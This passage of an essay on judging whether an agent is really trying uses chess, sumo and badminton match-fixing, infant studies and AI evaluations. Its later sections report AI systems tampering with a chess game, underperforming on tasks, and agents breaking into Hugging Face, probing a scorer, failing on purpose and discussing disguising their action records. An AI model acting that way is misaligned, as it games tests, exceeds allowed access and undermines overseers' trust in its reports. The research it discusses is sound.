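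Language models offer an example of the opposite attitude. In a 2025 study by Palisade Research, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, researchers told several models to win against a strong chess engine. The models could also affect the computer system that ran the game. Facing defeat, some of them tampered with the game instead of looking for better moves. An observer who assumed that these models were aiming at a recorded win would have predicted this behaviour better than one who assumed they were aiming to win at chess. In Suits's terms, they pursued the result without accepting the obstacles.

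The study is weaker evidence about what such models want in general, because the researchers supplied the aim. The instruction to win also left unclear whether the rules of chess were part of the task or just one way of carrying it out. A person would usually assume that the rules applied, because people who ask for a win at chess nearly always want a game. Some models may have interpreted the instruction differently, and others may have understood it in the usual way and ignored the rules.

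The same distinction applies to Ben in a case that involves no cheating. Suppose that Ana oversleeps on the last morning and the organisers award him the point. If he wanted only the result, he now has it, without effort or risk of losing. If he wanted to beat her, he will probably ask whether they can play the game in the afternoon.

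## Telling a player who cannot win from one who is not trying

Ben might ask to play the last game in the afternoon, rather than take a free point, even if he wants to lose to Ana. If her father pays him for every loss, a free point would cost him money. His moves can be just as ambiguous. Suppose that in the fifth game Ana leaves her king open to checkmate in two moves and Ben plays something else. He may want to win but be too weak a player to see the mate, or he may see it and avoid it because he wants to lose.

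We could estimate how hard Ben was trying if we knew how good he was, and vice versa, but we usually know neither for certain. Arghal and colleagues count this among the basic difficulties of judging goals by behaviour, since an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. A careful cheat will exploit this by making only mistakes that a weaker player might make.

### Any aim fits any play

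Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved how serious this problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which concerns machines that learn what people want by watching them. They split the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which covers everything that turns those values into actions. Ben's skill, forgetfulness and nerves all belong to the planner. An observer sees only the behaviour that the reward function and planner produce together.

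Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what Ben would do in every possible position. Even then, every reward function fits his behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores it and outputs Ben's moves. So if the changed-conditions test showed us how Ben would respond to every change, we still could not infer his aim without assuming something about how he gets from aims to moves.

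The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, even if such a planner seems contrived. The paper measures the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Ben's play must contain enough information to generate his moves, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does only that. But some useless explanations are hardly any longer, such as that Ben wants nothing and just makes these moves, or that he wants to make exactly these moves and does so perfectly.

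A sensible explanation might be that the player wants to win but overlooks knight moves and panics when short of time. It also has to specify which of his moves are mistakes, so it is probably longer than the useless explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but call this a conjecture. As evidence, they point out that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that the same person may judge it differently on different occasions.

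Their other result concerns Ben's case directly. If an explanation fits someone's behaviour, so does the explanation that reverses both the aim and the planner. The formula for the noisy-rational model shows why, because reversing the signs of both β and the value leaves it unchanged:

exp((−β) × (−value)) = exp(β × value)

If Ben wants to win and usually picks the better move, he plays exactly as he would if he wanted to lose and usually picked the move that served that goal worse. This is true in every position, with or without a bribe. The second explanation reverses both his goal and how he chooses moves, but in a program that takes only two minus signs, which add almost nothing to its length. Preferring the simpler explanation therefore doesn't help us choose between them. If Ben wants to win and a machine infers the opposite, it will try to help him by suggesting ways to lose.

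The proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Ben is the shortest, but they would need to know that explanation first.

We may still be able to know what Ben wants. People constantly judge one another's aims and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way of getting it, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. Dennett's rule that we should begin by treating an agent as rational is one such assumption. Orseau's calculation relies on another, because every agent on his list tends to move towards its goal and none reliably moves away from it. Both seem reasonable, but we couldn't infer what an agent wants from its behaviour without assumptions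 like these.

An appendix to the paper gives an example from poker. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely combination of cards could beat, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call, even though they give her opposite aims and opposite beliefs.

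If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when her chances are good or when they are bad. We would still need to be sure that the part labelled "chance of winning" really stood for that. If Alice were human, we would more likely wait for a hand in which she already knew Bob's cards. How she played it would probably tell us whether she was trying to win, but only because we assume she acts sensibly on what she knows.

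### Three missed wins

Bayes' rule makes it possible to state such assumptions as numbers. Suppose that a tournament official considers only two explanations of Ben's play: he is weak and wants to win, or he is strong and wants to lose. Here "strong" means only that he reliably sees easy wins, which a player well below Ana's level might do. Before looking at the games, the official gives the second explanation a probability of 5%. She assumes that a weak player misses an easy win 30% of the time and that a strong player who is throwing the game misses it 95% of the time, letting one through occasionally for show. (All these figures are invented.)

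Ben then misses three easy wins in a row. The official multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the chance that it gives to three misses:

strong and wants to lose: 0.05 × 0.95³ = 0.0429

weak and wants to win: 0.95 × 0.30³ = 0.0257

The probability that he is strong and wants to lose is now 0.0429 / (0.0429 + 0.0257), or about 63%. She has good reason to be suspicious, but not enough to punish him.

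More games under the same conditions might raise the figure further, but they couldn't answer the objection that Ben is weaker than she thought. Instead, the official gets Ana's father to withdraw his offer and makes sure that Ben knows. A strong player now has no reason to lose, and she assumes that he will find an easy win 95% of the time. A weak player will find it 70% of the time, as before. If Ben finds the next three, the probability that he is strong and was throwing games becomes

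0.63 × 0.95³ / (0.63 × 0.95³ + 0.37 × 0.70³) = 0.81

If he misses them instead, it becomes

0.63 × 0.05³ / (0.63 × 0.05³ + 0.37 × 0.30³) = 0.008

| What the official has seen | Probability that Ben is strong and was trying to lose |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| Three misses while losing pays | 63% |
| The same, then three finds once it no longer pays | 81% |
| The same, then three more misses once it no longer pays | 0.8% |

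A missed win counts against Ben while he has a financial reason to lose. Once that reason is gone, a missed win counts in his favour because it suggests he cannot win, whereas good play suggests he was losing on purpose.

The calculation assumes that Ben's ability stays the same when the incentive changes. Suppose the offer upset an honest, weak Ben so much that he couldn't concentrate, and that without it he finds easy wins 95% of the time. Three finds are then equally likely under both explanations, and the figure stays at 63%. The official can make the assumption more plausible by using positions of similar difficulty and giving Ben the same time, but the games can't prove it, because a Ben who always wanted to win but whose ability dropped whenever losing paid would leave the same record as a cheat.

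She also assumes that without the money, Ben would want to win if he is a strong player. But if he suspects a test, he may keep missing wins to protect his reputation.

The official has also overlooked the possibility that Ben is a weak player who took the money. Suppose she gives this explanation a probability of 5% as well, leaving 90% for an honest weak player, and assumes that a weak cheat also misses easy wins 95% of the time while he is being paid. After three misses while the payments continue and three after they stop, the probability of a strong cheat is only 0.3%, but that of a weak cheat is 64%. Both kinds of weak player miss equally often without payment, so the later misses can't distinguish them. The official would have to compare Ben's miss rates with and without payment over many more positions. An honest weak player would miss about 30% of easy wins under both conditions,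 whereas a weak cheat's rate would fall from 95% to 30% when the payments stopped.

### Failed attempts and refusals

Very young children can see what someone is trying and failing to do. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-olds an adult who failed to do simple things with five unfamiliar toys. The adult pulled at the ends of one toy, a small dumbbell, but his hand slipped off each time, so the children never saw it come apart.

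Forty children took part, in four groups of ten. One group saw the failed attempts, another saw the adult succeed, a third saw the adult handle the toys in other ways, and the fourth saw no demonstration. When the children got the toys themselves, those who had seen only failures performed about four of the five intended acts on average, roughly as many as those who had seen the adult succeed. The other two groups averaged about one. The children who had seen only failures were completing acts they had never seen anyone do, instead of copying the adult's failed movements.

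In a second experiment, a mechanical device with pincers made much the same movements on the dumbbell and slipped off in the same way. Children pulled the toy apart about six times as often after watching a person as after watching the device. Chi-Tai Huang, Cecilia Heyes and Tony Charman argued in 2002 that some of the original effect could come from what the failed attempts show about the toys, such as which parts belong together. This is a fair objection to the first experiment, but it explains less well why children would learn more from a person's failures than from a machine's.

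Meltzoff's adult always appeared to want to succeed, so his experiments don't show whether children can recognise somebody who doesn't want to. Tanya Behne and colleagues tested this in *Unwilling Versus Unable* (2005). An adult passed toys to infants across a table, but in some trials she was unwilling to hand one over, and teased the infant with it or played with it herself. In others she was unable to, for instance because she dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient with the unwilling adult, reaching for the toy or looking away more. Six-month-olds reacted in much the same way to both.

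Josep Call and colleagues had published a similar experiment with chimpanzees in 2004. A person fed them grapes through a hole in a transparent panel, and sometimes no grape came through. When the person was unwilling to give them the grape, the chimpanzees did more to get the person's attention, such as banging on the panel, and left earlier than when the person was clumsy or the grape wouldn't fit. Tomasello et al. (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, concluded from recent findings that some primates understand more about intentional action than researchers had believed, but that they don't join in with others as human children do.

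The apes may simply have disliked being teased. The researchers used several kinds of refusal and accident to make this explanation less likely, but they couldn't rule out every difference in the person's manner. The apes' task was also much easier than the official's, because the obstacle was in plain view and the unwilling person made no effort to look unable. Someone throwing a match tries hard to look unable, and an official can't see whether he really failed to notice something.

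### Wrestlers with seven wins

In professional sumo, the incentive to win changes from bout to bout, and researchers can look up who faced whom. A wrestler in the upper divisions fights fifteen bouts in a tournament. He normally rises in the rankings, which determine his pay, if he wins eight bouts and falls if he wins seven. Mark Duggan and Steven Levitt estimated in *Winning Isn't Everything: Corruption in Sumo Wrestling* (2002) that the eighth win moves a wrestler about four times as many places as an ordinary win.

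"Winning Isn't Everything: Corruption in Sumo Wrestling" examines about 32,000 bouts from 1989 to 2000. If every bout were an even contest, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish a 15-bout tournament with exactly seven wins, and the same share would finish with eight. Instead, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight.

Much of the difference arose on the last day. Levitt and Stephen Dubner report in *Freakonomics* (2005) that wrestlers with seven wins and seven losses won 79.6% of their bouts against opponents with eight wins and six losses. The wrestlers' past results against these opponents suggested that they would win only 48.7%. An opponent who already has eight wins loses little by being beaten, so he may have been willing to sell the bout or exchange it for a favour.

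But a wrestler who badly needs a win may fight harder. To separate extra effort from match-fixing, Duggan and Levitt looked at the same two men's next match, when neither needed the win so much. If the first result had come from extra effort, the wrestler who had needed it should have gone back to winning about half the time. He won only about 40%, which makes sense if he was losing on purpose in return for the earlier win. In later meetings, the rate went back to about half. The pattern also disappeared when newspapers were reporting accusations of match-fixing.

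As in the official's calculation, this method works only if ability stays constant. Tournaments are two months apart, and it is hard to see why a wrestler would become worse than one opponent for a single bout and then recover. The method can't show that any particular bout was rigged, because an honest wrestler with seven wins would also have won about half of these bouts. Evidence about particular bouts came in 2011, when police found messages on wrestlers' phones arranging results in advance, and the Japan Sumo Association cancelled its March tournament.

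### Four pairs trying to lose

At the 2012 London Olympics, badminton officials had to decide on the spot whether players were trying to win. Women's pairs played in groups of four, and the best two from each group went through to the knockout rounds. The top seeds, Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang of China, had already qualified before their last group match. Another Chinese pair had unexpectedly finished second in its group, so if Wang and Yu won, they might have to face that pair before the final. Their South Korean opponents had also qualified and did not want to win either.

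Both pairs served into the net and hit easy shots out of court, and their longest rally lasted four strokes. Later that evening, a second South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair played in much the same way, apparently to avoid meeting Wang and Yu in the next round. Spectators booed, and officials warned the players.

The world federation's code of conduct made it an offence not to use "one's best efforts to win a match". The federation disqualified all four pairs the next day under this rule and another against conduct harmful to the sport. Two of the disqualified pairs had won their matches despite trying to lose.

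The officials could be confident because they already knew the players' ability. Olympic pairs don't repeatedly serve into the net by accident, and everyone could work out what these pairs stood to gain from losing. Nobody would have suspected beginners who played like that.

The rule also meant that the federation didn't have to decide whether the players were trying to lose or only saving energy. Yu said that she and Wang had been saving their energy for the knockout rounds. A player who does that doesn't mind losing, whereas one who serves into the net on purpose is trying to lose, but both fail to use their best efforts. Nor did the federation have to deny that the players wanted to win the tournament, which was why they wanted to lose the match. It later changed the format so that a draw held after the group stage decides whom the second-placed pairs will meet, which removed much of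 the reason for losing.

### Effort relative to ability

Researchers who test language models face the official's problem, since a model that does a task badly may be unable to do it well or may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the second possibility separately. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

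goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, and the model could reach 18 cm by fully using its abilities. Its towers actually average 17 cm, so its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A score of 1 means the model is doing its best, even if a more capable model would do better, and a score below 0 means it does worse than chance.

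A model's result at full ability is difficult to find. Everitt and colleagues break each task into parts and test the model on each part alone. In the tower task, the model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and an imprecise way of measuring them. A single reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, but the average of sixteen readings is typically off by only 0.2 cm. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and picks the two blocks that look tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is what the model could have achieved if it had measured as carefully as in the separate test.

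They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four tasks of this kind, running each task thirty times for each number of blocks. In one task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them, which lowered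 its score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about them.

When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it built better towers, and when they told it that its answer didn't matter, it built worse ones. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than it could have. All eight models are now old, so their scores may be a poor guide to current models, but the method doesn't depend on those scores.

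A model that scores low may have another aim. Developers often train models to be brief and to finish promptly, so a model that measures once may be balancing accuracy against speed. Everitt and colleagues compare this to animals that save energy while they pursue a goal. Yu gave a similar explanation for how she played badminton.

A high score can be misleading for a different reason, which is that the method assumes a model tries harder on the small tests than on the large task. If it held back equally on both, the researchers would underestimate its ability and might give it a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that it is plausible because the models did worse on the larger tasks, and the longer text didn't explain the drop. That is good evidence that these models held back more on the larger tasks, but the same comparison couldn't detect a model that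 deliberately hid its ability throughout.

The same gap exists in chess. We can apply the formula to Ben's match by taking his rating as the measure of his ability. His expected score over ten games is 0.91 points, and that of the random player imagined earlier, who beats Ana once in 1,024 games, is about 0.01. Ben scored 1, so his goal-directedness is (1 − 0.01) / (0.91 − 0.01), or 1.1, which is above 1 only because he was a little lucky. But some players lose games on purpose for months to lower their ratings and enter tournaments with prizes for weaker players. If Ben had done this, the formula would measure his effort in this match against a rating he had lowered by not trying.

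Rajcic and Søgaard think that measuring effort relative to ability could help with cases like their stone that craves cheese, since a stone can do so little. The formula gives 0/0 for the stone because its actual, random and best results are all the same. This seems better than a score of 0, which is easily mistaken for a sign that the stone doesn't have the goal.

### What the agents were after

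In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, then investigated the aims of about 700 of these agents. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seem mainly to have wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

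Many of the agents were in the same position as Ben in the ninth game, when every legal move lost. Each had to obtain a secret piece of data by exploiting a specified weakness in a program, but the designers had accidentally included tasks where this was impossible. Since these agents could not succeed within the rules, we cannot infer their aims from their failure.

METR's most persuasive evidence is that, before the break-in, the agents had already found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal answers. But they lacked information about the scorer, and wrongly believed that it would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. An investigator who assumed that the agents knew this would have found their interest in the scorer baffling, and might well have concluded that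 their motive was to steal the answers.

METR also had the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. It used AI analysts to examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and to label every motive each one expressed, so an agent could have several labels.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' work | 89 |
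| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of the agents had both leading motives, so counting how many had each could not show which was the main motive. The analysts therefore also picked a main one for each agent. It was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Even this division is uncertain because, as METR points out, an agent might want another agent's records for some reason other than copying a solution.

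Some of the agents also failed on purpose. They gave up whatever chance they had of passing their own tasks in order to get information for the others, and in their reasoning they weighed their own loss against the group's gain. Their scores would look the same as those of agents that had tried everything and failed.

The written reasoning is better evidence than Ben's answer to a disciplinary committee would be. Many agents wrote that they were acting outside their task. They also discussed disguising the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, so they probably weren't writing it to mislead a reader. Still, such reasoning can leave out what influenced a model.

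METR had no time to check the labels from this analysis in detail. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR had noticed the analysts adopting the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that the analysts had given a misleading account.

An experiment like the official's would have been more decisive. Researchers could have given new copies of the agents a full description of the scorer, or told them truthfully that it checked only the answer, and then seen whether they still tried to get into Hugging Face. Agents that had been trying to get in for information about the scorer should have stopped. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed it even to its own researchers.
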